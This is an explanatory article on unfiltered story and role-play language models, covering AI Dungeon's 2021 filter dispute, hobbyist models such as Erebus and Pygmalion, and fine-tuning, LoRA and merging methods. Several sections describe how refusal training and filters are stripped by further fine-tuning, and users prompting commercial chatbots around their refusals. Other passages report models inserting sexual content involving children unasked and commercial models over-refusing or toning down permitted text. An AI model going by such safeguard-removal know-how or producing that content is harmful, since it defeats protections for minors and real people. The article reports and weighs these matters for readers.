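# Unfiltered story-generating language models: who makes them, how they spread and what harm they do

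## What is an unfiltered story-generating model?

An unfiltered story-generating language model is a computer program that writes fiction, including sexually explicit fiction, without refusing requests or having its output blocked by a second program. Hobbyists make many of these models. They download a language model that a company or research group has published, train it further on adult stories or role-play, and put the result online. Anyone with a capable home computer can then download it and run it privately. By contrast, ChatGPT, the best-known commercial chatbot, still restricted erotic writing in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

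### How a language model continues a text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. One example is GPT-J 6B, a small, well-documented model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021 and from which several early adult-fiction models were built. EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, the description published with the model, gives its core function as predicting the next token. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave, defines a token as a word or a piece of a word.

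Software splits the text into tokens and converts them to numbers. The model runs those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 50,257 tokens in GPT-J. The software then picks one token, usually by a random draw that favors likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A page of fiction takes several hundred rounds. GPT-J can take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 English words, so the opening of a long story is eventually left out of the calculation.

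The weights are the numbers that the model multiplies by. GPT-J has 6,053,381,344 of them. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a radio report, compares weights to the knobs and dials on a machine, which is fair except that nobody sets the weights by hand. Training software sets them. It feeds real text to the model and calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9 and about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.

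EleutherAI trained GPT-J on 402 billion tokens from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection that the group describes as containing profanity and lewd language. Any ability GPT-J has to write detective stories or sex scenes comes from training on similar text, which adjusted its weights, and not from rules that someone programmed.

All of this is stored in a file, which for GPT-J is about 12 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers, people can only send text in and get text back. If the public can download it, the model is open-weight, a term that the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* applies to trained parameters that people can download and use locally. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a company can withdraw a faulty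 model from its own service but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have.

### Base models, fine-tuned models and chatbots

GPT-J is a base model, which means its developer, EleutherAI, trained it only to continue text. If a user types in a question, GPT-J may answer it or may produce more questions, because questions often came in lists in its training text. EleutherAI warns users that GPT-J will not respond the way ChatGPT does, because OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to follow instructions.

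That additional training is a form of fine-tuning. It often uses the same next-token exercise as before, but it starts from finished weights and uses a much smaller, chosen body of text. The documentation of KoboldAI, a browser-based program for writing with language models, lists community models that show the difference in scale. The makers of Lit-6B fine-tuned GPT-J on 2 gigabytes of light novels, erotica and annotated literature, about 0.25% of the size of the Pile. Pygmalion-6B, a conversational model, was fine-tuned on 56 megabytes of dialogue, less than 0.01% of the size of the Pile.

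The same base model can also become an ordinary assistant. In March 2023 a team at the software company Databricks fine-tuned GPT-J on 52,000 examples of instructions with suitable responses. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote that the model had been "extremely difficult to interact with" but now felt much more like ChatGPT. OpenAI likewise writes that language models can continue any text, but that it has fine-tuned its own on conversations in which the model plays a single participant, the assistant.

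A model that writes erotic fiction and one that acts as a polite assistant can share nearly all of their training. The difference comes from a second round of training, which uses comparatively little text and which a hobbyist can afford to run.

### What stops a commercial chatbot

Two separate mechanisms keep a chatbot from writing explicit fiction, and people often run them together.

Refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of requests it should decline and how to decline them. WYSU describes legions of workers who teach models when and how to refuse. After this training, "I can't help with that" is a very probable continuation of certain requests. Because the mechanism is statistical, the model still answers some harmful requests and refuses some innocent ones.

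A content filter is software separate from the chatbot's weights, often a second, smaller model. It checks what the user typed or what the chatbot wrote and blocks some of it. Even if the chatbot writes a scene without refusing, the filter may keep the reader from seeing it.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training but not the company's filter, which runs on the company's servers. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, but they also call such filters "trivial" to disable for anyone who holds the model. OpenAI makes a similar point in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models it released. It tells businesses that in some contexts they will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into the company's hosted products.

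A freshly downloaded instruction-following model still declines whatever its developer taught it to decline, but its new owner can fine-tune it again. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that a determined attacker could train the refusals away, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Even fine-tuning with no bad intent can weaken them.

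OpenAI's experience seems to point the other way. The company announced an erotica mode for adult ChatGPT users in October 2025 and shelved it the following March. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) lists two technical problems among the reasons. Engineers found it unexpectedly hard to get models built to avoid sexual content to produce it reliably, and training on sexual text also brought out illegal scenarios that they struggled to filter. But OpenAI needed a product that would write explicit scenes reliably and stay within the law, a much higher standard than that of a hobbyist who only wants the model to stop refusing.

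Models vary greatly in how much refusal training they have to begin with. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of why models turn down harmless requests, also tested several developers' official instruction-following models on clearly harmful ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, complied with about 70% of them.

Commercial chatbots also vary in how strictly they filter. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relays a report that explicit uses make up "well over half" of the traffic to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. "Filtered chatbot" therefore refers only to the stricter commercial chatbots.

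### Three kinds of unfiltered model

Three kinds of model are called "unfiltered", and they behave differently even when a story contains nothing explicit. For example, a user might give each one this opening line for a murder story: *Mrs Aldous found the butler in the pantry at six, with the bread knife in his back.* The responses described here are invented, but they follow from what each kind of model learned in training.

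A **story model** is an unfiltered model that someone has fine-tuned on fiction to continue a narrative. Given part of a story, it writes what comes next, with no greeting or remark about the task, until the software cuts it off. The writer then edits the text, adds a paragraph and runs the model again. KoboldAI recommends this turn-taking for what it calls Novel models. It has a separate NSFW ("not safe for work") label for models with a strong bias towards explicit material, but most of those are Novel models too, according to the program's documentation.

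A **role-play model** is an unfiltered model fine-tuned to speak as a character in a conversation. If the user casts it as a police inspector, for example, it might write that the inspector kneels by the body and asks who else had a key to the pantry, then stop so that the user can write the next line. Software can help keep the model to its own part. KoboldAI's chatbot mode puts the speaker's name in front of each line and prevents the model from writing the user's part. The model has to learn the rest in training. According to the documentation, a Novel model used in that mode can quickly slip out of the conversation format.

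A **refusal-removed model** is a general-purpose assistant that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. It still responds like an assistant. If the prompt is the bare line about the butler, the output might be three tidy paragraphs followed by an offer to add a twist.

A filtered chatbot would do almost exactly the same, because sensible refusal training and filters don't block murder mysteries. The two differ only later, for example when the user asks for a fully detailed sex scene between the inspector and the widow. The filtered chatbot may decline, end the scene before the sex, or have its reply blocked. The refusal-removed model writes the scene in the same helpful tone it used for the pantry. A story model or role-play model would also write it, probably better, because it was trained on a lot of similar prose.

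A filtered chatbot can also soften text without refusing a request. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sensitive text without telling it to clean the text up. The model systematically toned the text down, greatly reducing derogatory and taboo language. For a novelist this can be more annoying than a refusal, since the chatbot appears to cooperate but makes a murderer's dialogue too polite.

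The three kinds overlap. For example, KoboldAI lists a model called PPO-Pygway-6b, whose maker blended the weights of a novel-writing model, a role-play model and a third model tuned for chat. Someone can also take an assistant with its refusals intact and fine-tune it on fiction until it rarely refuses, which produces a model that fits two of the definitions.

### Models that had no refusals to remove

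Many story models are called "uncensored" even though nobody removed a restriction from them. KoboldAI's *GPT-NeoX-20B-Erebus* describes one example, an adult-fiction model in the Erebus series built on GPT-NeoX-20B. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) presents that base model as a plain next-token predictor with openly released weights. Nobody trained the model to refuse requests at any stage between its release and its adaptation for erotica.

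*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a study of what changes inside a model after its base training, cites earlier work in which even base models refused some harmful instructions. A likely reason is that their training text includes many examples of people refusing things. This matters less for fiction, because a story model usually receives half a paragraph of prose to continue, which is unlikely to prompt a refusal.

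This distinction matters because most of the research is about refusal-removed models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the security company 10a Labs, defines uncensoring as deliberately removing the safety behaviour that a developer trained into the weights, which excludes story models made from base models. The company classed only 92 of the 1,643 applications it examined, all built on uncensored models, as explicit role-play or storytelling. General chatbots, cybersecurity tools and document-processing software were all far more common.

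Search methods have the same bias. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, gathered 17,104 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 15,732 of them through searches on "uncensorship" terms. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "unalign". His list also includes "roleplay", so it takes in some of the second kind, but it has no term for erotica or adult novels. A search like his could easily miss GPT-NeoX-20B-Erebus, because the model's description warns of X-rated output without using any of his terms.

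Numbers from these studies are therefore a poor guide to explicit fiction. They leave out story models that nobody labelled "uncensored", and they include thousands of models whose users may want help with hacking, or just an assistant that lectures them less. Models with the label also don't always comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models, which complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones.

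### Unfiltered does not mean unlawful

In many countries adults may lawfully write, sell and read explicit fiction about other adults. The Next Web notes that several US states have passed or proposed laws that make platforms check users' ages before showing them adult material, which suggests that adults are allowed to see it. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi summarises an earlier edition of OpenAI's rulebook as treating erotica as sensitive content, acceptable in some contexts, while banning sexual content involving minors altogether.

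"Unfiltered" describes what a model will write when asked, and being unfiltered does not in itself harm anyone. The same model can write a bedroom scene that any publisher could print, a sexual fantasy about a real, identifiable neighbour, or sexual text about children that is criminal in some countries. When the model runs on a home computer, its developer cannot see which of these the user has asked for.

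## Who makes these models, and why?

The online game AI Dungeon shaped much of the hobby. Its maker, unlike the developer of a downloaded model, could see what people wrote. In April 2021 the company began scanning private stories for banned content, and the dispute that followed led some players to look for models that no company could monitor or switch off.

### AI Dungeon and its filter

Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player types what their character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton, the company's co-founder, had fine-tuned GPT-2, a model whose weights OpenAI had published, on roughly 30 megabytes of text, including interactive stories from a community website. According to Utah Business, a regional magazine, 100,000 people played in the first week, and six weeks later the game had more than a million players.

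Some players soon discovered that the game wrote sex scenes fluently, and others found that it wrote them unasked. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) mentions people who tried to travel by mounting a dragon, only for the story to turn sexual. In the early months, players also reported that the game had put children in sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that blocked suggestions containing certain words, but some players thought this improved the erotic writing because the model used euphemisms instead.

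In July 2020 Latitude began paying to use GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI made most customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. One long-time player called the improvement in storytelling "heavenly". Using GPT-3 also made the game dependent on a supplier that could change its terms.

OpenAI did so the following spring, and the two companies give different accounts of how this began. OpenAI told WIRED that a new monitoring system had found players typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, Latitude writes that it learned players were publishing such stories and took the matter to OpenAI itself. Latitude says it agreed with the ban but had to either build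 a filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and ordinary fantasy violence. It built its own, but by early May an OpenAI spokesperson was telling WIRED that Latitude would have to use OpenAI's.

Latitude turned on its filter on 26 April without telling players. People complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set it off. In VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, right after a swear word. In another of this player's stories, it stopped a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. VICE also saw screenshots of text that the filter should have caught but didn't.

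False alarms were more serious because Latitude's staff read flagged stories. If a flag looked correct, they "may look at the user's other stories" as well. Walton told VICE that this happened in very few cases. Some players objected to even a few, because their stories were more like diaries. One, who used the game to work through childhood sexual abuse, compared the news to learning that there had been a hidden camera in the bedroom all along.

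The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. Many players accepted the rule against sexual content involving children but objected to how Latitude enforced it, or to what the company might forbid next. One wrote on the game's chat server that almost everyone might accept such a ban, but that it was hard to get invested in a product whose rules would be "increasingly and arbitrarily expanded over time".

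Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021. It later admitted that the text it had used to fine-tune its model contained unsafe material, which players had found. The company removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data as well. The game therefore kept putting prohibited content into players' stories, and Latitude banned some players for text they had not written.

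Latitude's account holds up, even though the company had since changed its main supplier and had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. Players had been reporting unprompted content of this kind since the game's first months. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, confirms the main point in a New York Times essay of October 2025, reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*. He writes that users started some of these scenes and the AI started others.

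### What players typed

On 18 April of the same month, an engineer using the name AetherDevSecOps found a flaw that let anyone read unpublished stories in bulk. Latitude fixed it, and on 28 April the engineer published *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), which included an analysis of stories downloaded through the flaw. The analysis gave an unusual view of how people use a story generator when they think no one else will read the results.

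The download covered all of the roughly 343,000 adventures that players had created over four days. The engineer discarded multiplayer games, copied adventures and any adventures beyond a user's fifth, which left 188,000. The analysis covered only the 3.9 million entries in these that players had typed themselves, not the AI's replies or the opening prompts. A script searched the entries for words from a list. It marked an adventure as explicit if it contained a word with only a lewd use, and as merely not safe for work if it contained a word with both lewd and innocent uses. The wider not-safe-for-work category, which included the explicit adventures, made up 46.3% of the total, and explicit adventures alone made up 31.4%.

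The engineer calls these figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. Ignoring everything the AI wrote also pushes them down. But 46.3% could easily be too high, because one word was enough to mark a whole adventure, adventures averaged about 20 typed entries, and ambiguous words will sometimes have been used innocently. The 31.4% figure is more reliable.

Nobody can check either figure properly, because the engineer deleted the stories and published only counts of common phrases. Both figures also describe adventures, not people. VICE's statement that "roughly half of the game's content is porn" therefore goes well beyond the evidence, as does the engineer's own remark about "almost half of the userbase". The analysis did not measure how many adventures involved children. It does support the claim that players typed something sexual in about a third of adventures over four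 days in one game.

Adler cites the finding in his essay. After months of internal debate, he writes, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models altogether.

### How AI Dungeon moderates now

Latitude now tries to restrain the model instead of policing the player. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, the software generates several possible replies to each thing the player types. If one fails a filter for text that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children, the software can swap in another. If no reply passes, the player gets an error message but no warning, suspension or ban. Latitude does not moderate unpublished single-player stories. Published scenarios must follow community guidelines and get an automatic age rating, which their writers can ask a person to review.

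Any AI Dungeon player can get adult content by changing the safety setting, which starts at "Safe", according to the game's guidebook. Some of the models still refuse occasionally. Latitude, the game's developer, tells players that a reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't continue" comes from the model's training and not from Latitude's own filter, so a permissive service can still produce refusals that its suppliers trained into their models.

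Latitude's privacy promise also has limits. The company writes that humans never review cases in which the AI hits its boundaries. But AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes a button for players who think the filter has made a mistake, which sends the story anonymously "for review". Latitude encrypts stored stories, but it has to pass decrypted text to the model to generate the next reply. Players have to trust the company to handle their stories as it says, which people who run a model at home don't have to do.

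### From AI Dungeon to KoboldAI, Pygmalion and LLaMA

Players began leaving within days of the filter's arrival. The Utah Business reporter watched the chat server of NovelAI, a new rival, grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members before even an early test version was available. NovelAI planned to use GPT-Neo, an open-weight model that OpenAI did not control, but NovelAI was still a company running a service.

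KoboldAI, a free writing program, let people play without depending on a company like Latitude. They could run it on their own machines or, for free, on Google's. It could import a player's existing AI Dungeon adventures, and its documentation promised a way to play "like AI Dungeon Unleashed". *Favorite Old Models*, a hobbyist's annotated list, describes it as the biggest open-source alternative to AI Dungeon and NovelAI in its day. One KoboldAI model, called Adventure, closely imitated AI Dungeon and was trained on "very similar data". That data may have included some of the unsafe material that players had found in Latitude's training text.

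Very few people made these models. One of the two model lists in KoboldAI's documentation contains seven community models. Someone called Mr Seeker made four of them, including the erotic-fiction model Erebus, VE_FORBRYDERNE made two, and Haru made one. Far more people certainly used the models, so a few volunteers could supply a whole community.

Character.AI, a site where people create and talk to their own chatbots, gave users another reason to leave commercial services. It blocks sexual conversations with a notice that the reply doesn't meet its guidelines. 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality*, a 2023 feature, attributes this strictness to investors and to the company's presence in mobile app stores. Pygmalion-6B, a small role-play model built on GPT-J, offered the same kind of conversation without the block. KoboldAI's documentation calls Pygmalion-6B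 a proof of concept and warns that it can produce X-rated text. The documentation gives no motive for the project, so the link to Character.AI's filter is a plausible inference from what the model does.

Before Pygmalion, hobbyists often recommended Erebus for chatting, even though its makers had trained it on erotic stories. *Favorite Old Models* names Pygmalion 6B and MythoMax 13B as later fan favourites. MythoMax is a merge based on Llama 2, part of the LLaMA series that the technology company Meta began releasing in 2023. Some versions of Erebus used an older Meta series, OPT, whose licence prohibited commercial use, but Llama 2's licence allowed most of it.

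These hobbyists worked with the latest base model released by a research group or a large company, and switched when a better one appeared. None of them trained a base model from scratch.

### What makers and users say they want

The 404 Media feature has the fullest interviews, but most of the people in it write character cards and do not train models. Many of them ran only the chat program on their own computers. It sent the conversation to OpenAI's GPT or a similar commercial model, which they had prompted in ways that got around its refusals. The interviews are good evidence of what role-players want, but weaker evidence about people like Mr Seeker, who spend their time preparing training text.

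Privacy is a recurring reason. One bot maker said a hosted service always carries the risk of "someone on the other side reading what you write". This had happened to AI Dungeon players. A local model avoids that risk.

Others value the chance to try out desires they would find awkward to raise with a partner. A maker told 404 Media that people in the community joke that "bots made them gay", because the conversations let them explore their feelings safely. One man told VICE that he used AI Dungeon to explore sadomasochistic fantasies because his wife did not share the interest and he would not cheat on her. Chatbot users can also put in as little effort as they like, whereas human role-play partners expect replies about as long as their own.

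Many makers do it because they enjoy the writing. One spends the day thinking about a character's personality and plot, writes a description covering age and appearance, then works out how the character would feel about the person talking to it. Another, Shiso Fox, uses bots to prepare for erotic role-play with real people. He complains that commercial models are too deferential, so a good character card has to supply "a direction and vision". People who write other amateur fiction enjoy much the same things, and the sex is sometimes incidental to that enjoyment.

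Resentment is another motive. Makers described losing accounts, moving from one platform to the next, and worrying that a surge of erotic text would provoke another round of bans. One called filtering "lobotomizing" and claimed it makes a model worse at everything, but offered no test of this. OpenAI's customers were still making a milder version of the complaint in late 2025. *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on the company's user forum, accuses it of "sterilizing art" by refusing things its written rules allow.

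All of this comes from a few dozen people at most, those who were willing to talk. Someone warned the 404 Media reporter to expect death threats for asking. There seems to be no survey of the ages, sexes or countries of the people who train or use community models, or of how many care mainly about erotica. The closest figure is for a different group, most of whom have probably never downloaded a model. Research that Fortune (2025) reported put the number of active users of chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding at about 29 million, not counting users of Character.AI or ordinary assistants.

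### The argument over user control

The makers argue that adults writing in private should decide what goes into their stories. Nobody has to be filmed or paid to act out a written story. One user called erotic role-play "a harmless interaction with a text-based AI" as long as people follow the law. Latitude's experience is good evidence for this side, since an attempt to block one narrow category also blocked innocent stories and exposed private ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later used some of the same reasoning. After his company promised erotica for adults in October 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported, he wrote that it was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films.

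Adler writes that at the time of the 2021 ban, his team worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, and about what a volatile sexual exchange might do to someone already struggling with their mental health. "Erotica itself wasn't the problem," he writes. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers raised the same concern about dependency when they unanimously opposed the company's erotica plan in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They added that minors would find ways to access it. Employees had warned of compulsive use and of a drift towards more extreme material.

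These objections apply unevenly to community models. Attachment is a more plausible danger with a role-play model, which answers as a lover or friend, than with a story model that continues a novel in the third person. Use by minors is a bigger problem with downloaded models than with ChatGPT, because OpenAI at least tried to estimate users' ages, while KoboldAI's documentation only warned that Pygmalion was not suitable for minors.

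The claim that nobody gets hurt also has limits that the makers tend not to mention. 404 Media found that the role-play scenarios people were sharing in 2023 included sexual impersonations of real people and the grooming of minors. Real people have an interest in whether they are made into sexual characters, but no say in it. Users also don't control everything the model writes, as Latitude's banned players found out. Someone at home can delete a scene that the model introduces unasked, but only after reading it.

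### How much adult text commercial services allow

OpenAI has moved back and forth on sexual content. In February 2025 it loosened its rules to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, which Fortune (2025) describes as part of a retreat from "AI paternalism". 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* recalls that in August Altman still said the company had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar", although it would "juice growth". Two months later he announced erotica for verified adults. The plan covered erotic text but not images, voice or video.

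Checking users' ages was a large part of the problem. OpenAI's software at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that could have let in some 12 million of them. In March 2026 the company shelved the plan indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI wants to wait for long-term research. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), the legal scholar Gus Hurwitz interprets the decision as a business one, made when the company could not risk alarming investors.

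Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that in August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it detects as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT without romantic language. Separating users by age might eventually make an adult mode easier to defend, but A Crítica found in September that OpenAI still had not set a launch date for one.

xAI has gone the other way. Its chatbot Grok has looser restrictions, as TechSpot notes, and the company offers animated companions, including a flirtatious character called Ani. Together with AI Dungeon and the dedicated companion apps, this means that an adult who wants a machine to write erotica at the end of 2026 doesn't have to download anything.

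It is unknown whether this has reduced demand for community models. No published figures seem to track people moving from one to the other, and OpenAI's adult mode never opened, so demand before and after it can't be compared. The makers' motives suggest a partial effect. In 2023 one maker complained that local models took ten times the effort, and people who accepted that only to avoid refusals might well return to a permissive commercial service. People who left because a company could read their stories would have little reason to return, especially if they had to prove their age first.

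Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, stopped reading players' private stories in August 2021, which removed one of their main grievances. Hobbyists still went on to build Erebus on GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI released in 2022. This is weak evidence that the grievance was not the hobbyists' only motive.

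## How is such a model made and run on a home computer?

Mr Seeker trained Erebus, an adult-fiction model for the KoboldAI community, on a large collection of other people's stories. KoboldAI lists six sources for the version built on GPT-NeoX-20B. One is Literotica, a website for amateur erotic fiction, from which Mr Seeker took only stories that readers had scored at 4.5 out of 5 or higher. Another is a story site where the cut-off was a score of 90. The other four are a private set of X-rated stories, a story collection used in full, novels with an adult rating, and stories from a site for fans of animal characters.

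Using reader ratings to choose stories takes less work than having an editor choose them, but ratings measure how much people liked a story, not what happens in it. KoboldAI's description doesn't mention checking the subject matter or getting the authors' permission.

The stories also carried genre tags, in a bracketed line with the word "Genre" and a list. The model processes a tag as text that comes before the story, so in training it learns which words tend to follow which tags. A user who types a similar line above an opening paragraph will usually get a story in that genre.

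Mr Seeker later made a third generation from the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. KoboldAI's *LLaMA2-13B-Erebus* lists eight sources totalling 2.3 billion tokens, with the two cut-offs lowered to 3.0 and 70. At roughly four characters a token, that is about 9 gigabytes of text. The lower cut-offs suggest that Mr Seeker accepted weaker stories to get more text.

Other early makers used much less text. Lit-6B's 2 gigabytes of fiction is less than a quarter of that, and Pygmalion-6B's 56 megabytes of dialogue is well under a hundredth. Pygmalion's makers had a narrower job, because GPT-J could already produce conversation of a sort and they mainly had to teach it to stay in character and keep to a fixed layout. They also started from an existing conversational version of GPT-J, according to PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion 6B*, and trained it on about 48.5 million tokens. Since 56 megabytes is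 only about 14 million tokens, they must have trained it on much of the text several times.

Training also came to require less hardware. Mr Seeker trained the GPT-NeoX version of Erebus on a cluster of Google's machine-learning chips with 256 cores, far beyond a home computer. The third generation took eight workstation graphics cards and a single pass through the text, and Pygmalion took four cards.

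At this stage no one has used the finished model, so there are no private chats with it to read, but the training text can include people's earlier conversations. Pygmalion's dialogue came from "multiple sources" and included both real conversations and partly machine-written ones.

### Why explicit scenes turn up unasked

Fine-tuning adds up the −log *p* penalty for every token in the training text and adjusts the weights to make the total smaller:

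loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given the text before it". The formula rewards the model only for predicting the next token in the stories, and it has no term for what a user asked for.

Suppose two characters are alone in a room. To use invented numbers, the scene might turn explicit next in 1 of 100 such passages in general fiction and 30 of 100 in an adult collection. If the model gives the explicit turn a probability of q, its average penalty on the adult collection is −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q). The penalty is about 1.39 at q = 0.01, the value the model might have learned from general fiction, and reaches its minimum of about 0.61 at q = 0.3. Training on the adult collection therefore pushes the model towards that collection's frequency, which it will apply to any similar scene, including one in a story the user meant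 to keep clean.

Small chances add up over a long story. If each new paragraph has a 0.1% chance of turning explicit, a 20-paragraph story has a 2% chance of doing so at some point. At 3% a paragraph, the chance is 46%. After the first explicit sentence, the chance of more rises, because that sentence is now part of the text the model continues from.

This fits what the makers tell users. In his model descriptions, Mr Seeker warns of a "very strong NSFW bias", and KoboldAI tells users they will have to correct an adult model more often if they use it for an ordinary story. The same mechanism probably explains some of the sexual scenes that AI Dungeon players complained about.

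Role-play training uses the same formula, but the software adds up the penalty only over the character's lines, so the model learns to answer the user and not to speak for them. This is easy to get wrong. *Alice v1.1*, the description of a hobbyist's first fine-tune, reports that a bug in version 1.0 trained the model on both sides of the conversation.

### Training less than one percent of the weights

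Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. For each one, the graphics cards have to hold the weight, its latest correction and usually running averages of earlier corrections, so the memory needed is several times the size of the model. In 2024 the hobbyist group Anthracite fully fine-tuned a model with 22 billion weights. According to anthracite-org's *magnum v4 22b*, a hosting company lent the group eight H100s, which are expensive data-centre cards.

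Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. The software makes two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and then uses W + BA in place of W. The product BA is the same size as W, so it can change all 16.8 million weights. But training only has to find the 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers in B and A, which is 0.8% of the original count.

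The number 16 is called the rank. It limits the addition because every column of BA is a mixture of the same 16 columns, so the shifts can't all vary independently. Makers who want a bigger change choose a higher rank. At rank 128, the same matrix needs 1,048,576 trained numbers, which is still only about 6% of the numbers in the full matrix.

That rank was used for an adult-story model built on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Training took about 13 hours on one data-centre card, according to *Llama-3.1-Literotica-8B*, a page from Featherless, a company that rents out access to community models.

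A larger model can fit on home equipment if the maker also compresses the frozen weights. BirdToast published the full settings for a role-play version of Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion weights, in *gemma4-31b-glimmer-rp-adapter*. The rank was 16, the frozen weights took 4 bits each, and the software could use at most 16 gibibytes of memory on one graphics card and 24 on another. Expensive gaming cards have that much. The settings list the loss as "nll", for negative log-likelihood, which is the sum given by the formula above.

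Low-rank training produces a small file called an adapter. Users can load it on top of the original model, or the maker can add BA to W once and publish a complete new model.

A maker can also train just one of the original matrices. Gryphe's *Gemma-4-31B-StyleTune* describes retraining the last matrix in Gemma, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token. The other 833 blocks of weights stayed the same, and training finished overnight on consumer hardware. On 200 role-play prompts, clichés fell from 1.23 to 0.52 per 100 words. Gryphe did the counting, and the count doesn't measure whether anyone preferred the new prose, but the result shows that a hobbyist can change a model's style by retraining a single matrix.

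People who train at home need no data center, so no supplier is in a position to ask what the model is for.

### Merging

It is possible to make a new model without any training. A merge combines the weights of existing models, and the simplest kind is an average. Nerybus is a 50/50 merge of Erebus and Nerys, a model that Mr Seeker had trained mostly on clean novels. If a particular weight is 0.30 in Nerys and 0.10 in Erebus, it becomes 0.20 in Nerybus. In general:

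w(new) = λ · w(Nerys) + (1 − λ) · w(Erebus), with λ = 0.5

Averaging the two models' weights gives readable text because both started from the same base, Meta's OPT. Each consists of OPT's weights plus the changes from its own fine-tuning, so their average is OPT's weights plus half of each set of changes. Models with different bases have their abilities spread over their weights in different ways, so averaging them would normally produce nonsense.

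*OPT-6.7B-Nerybus-Mix* calls the results "pretty coherent" but says there was no formal evaluation. Averaging may not have removed the sexual content. *OPT 13B*, which describes a larger 50/50 mix with 13 billion weights, warns of a very strong bias towards explicit material. The warning has the same wording as the one for Erebus, so someone may have copied it without testing the merge.

Hobbyists then merge models that are already merges. The makers of Tiefighter, a story model built on Llama 2, blended in one model at 5% to weaken a bias towards adventure games, then applied a storywriting adapter and "repeated the same trick" at 10%. *LLaMA2 13B Tiefighter GGUF* lists more than a dozen ingredients "as far as we can track them", one of which contains undisclosed models. The third generation of Erebus also went into later merges, including *Psyfighter Erebus Slerp*, which mixes it with another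 story model in proportions that vary from layer to layer. FriendliAI's *Arteon_Symphony*, a merge of two Gemma-based writing models, shows that the practice continues in 2026.

After a few rounds of merging, nobody can say exactly which stories a model learned from. This makes it hard to check whether the training text was lawful, since the person who made the merge may never have seen that text.

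### Role-play models in 2025 and 2026

Mr Seeker trained a base model on stories written by people. Many newer makers start from an instruction-following model, often Gemma 4, and train it partly on text written by another language model.

Magnum was an early example. Its makers set out to copy the prose of Claude 3, a series of commercial models from Anthropic. Several of their datasets have names that refer to Claude or to Opus, the largest model in that series. Two years later, AliceThirty's *G4-Alice-v1.0-31B* listed datasets named after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5.

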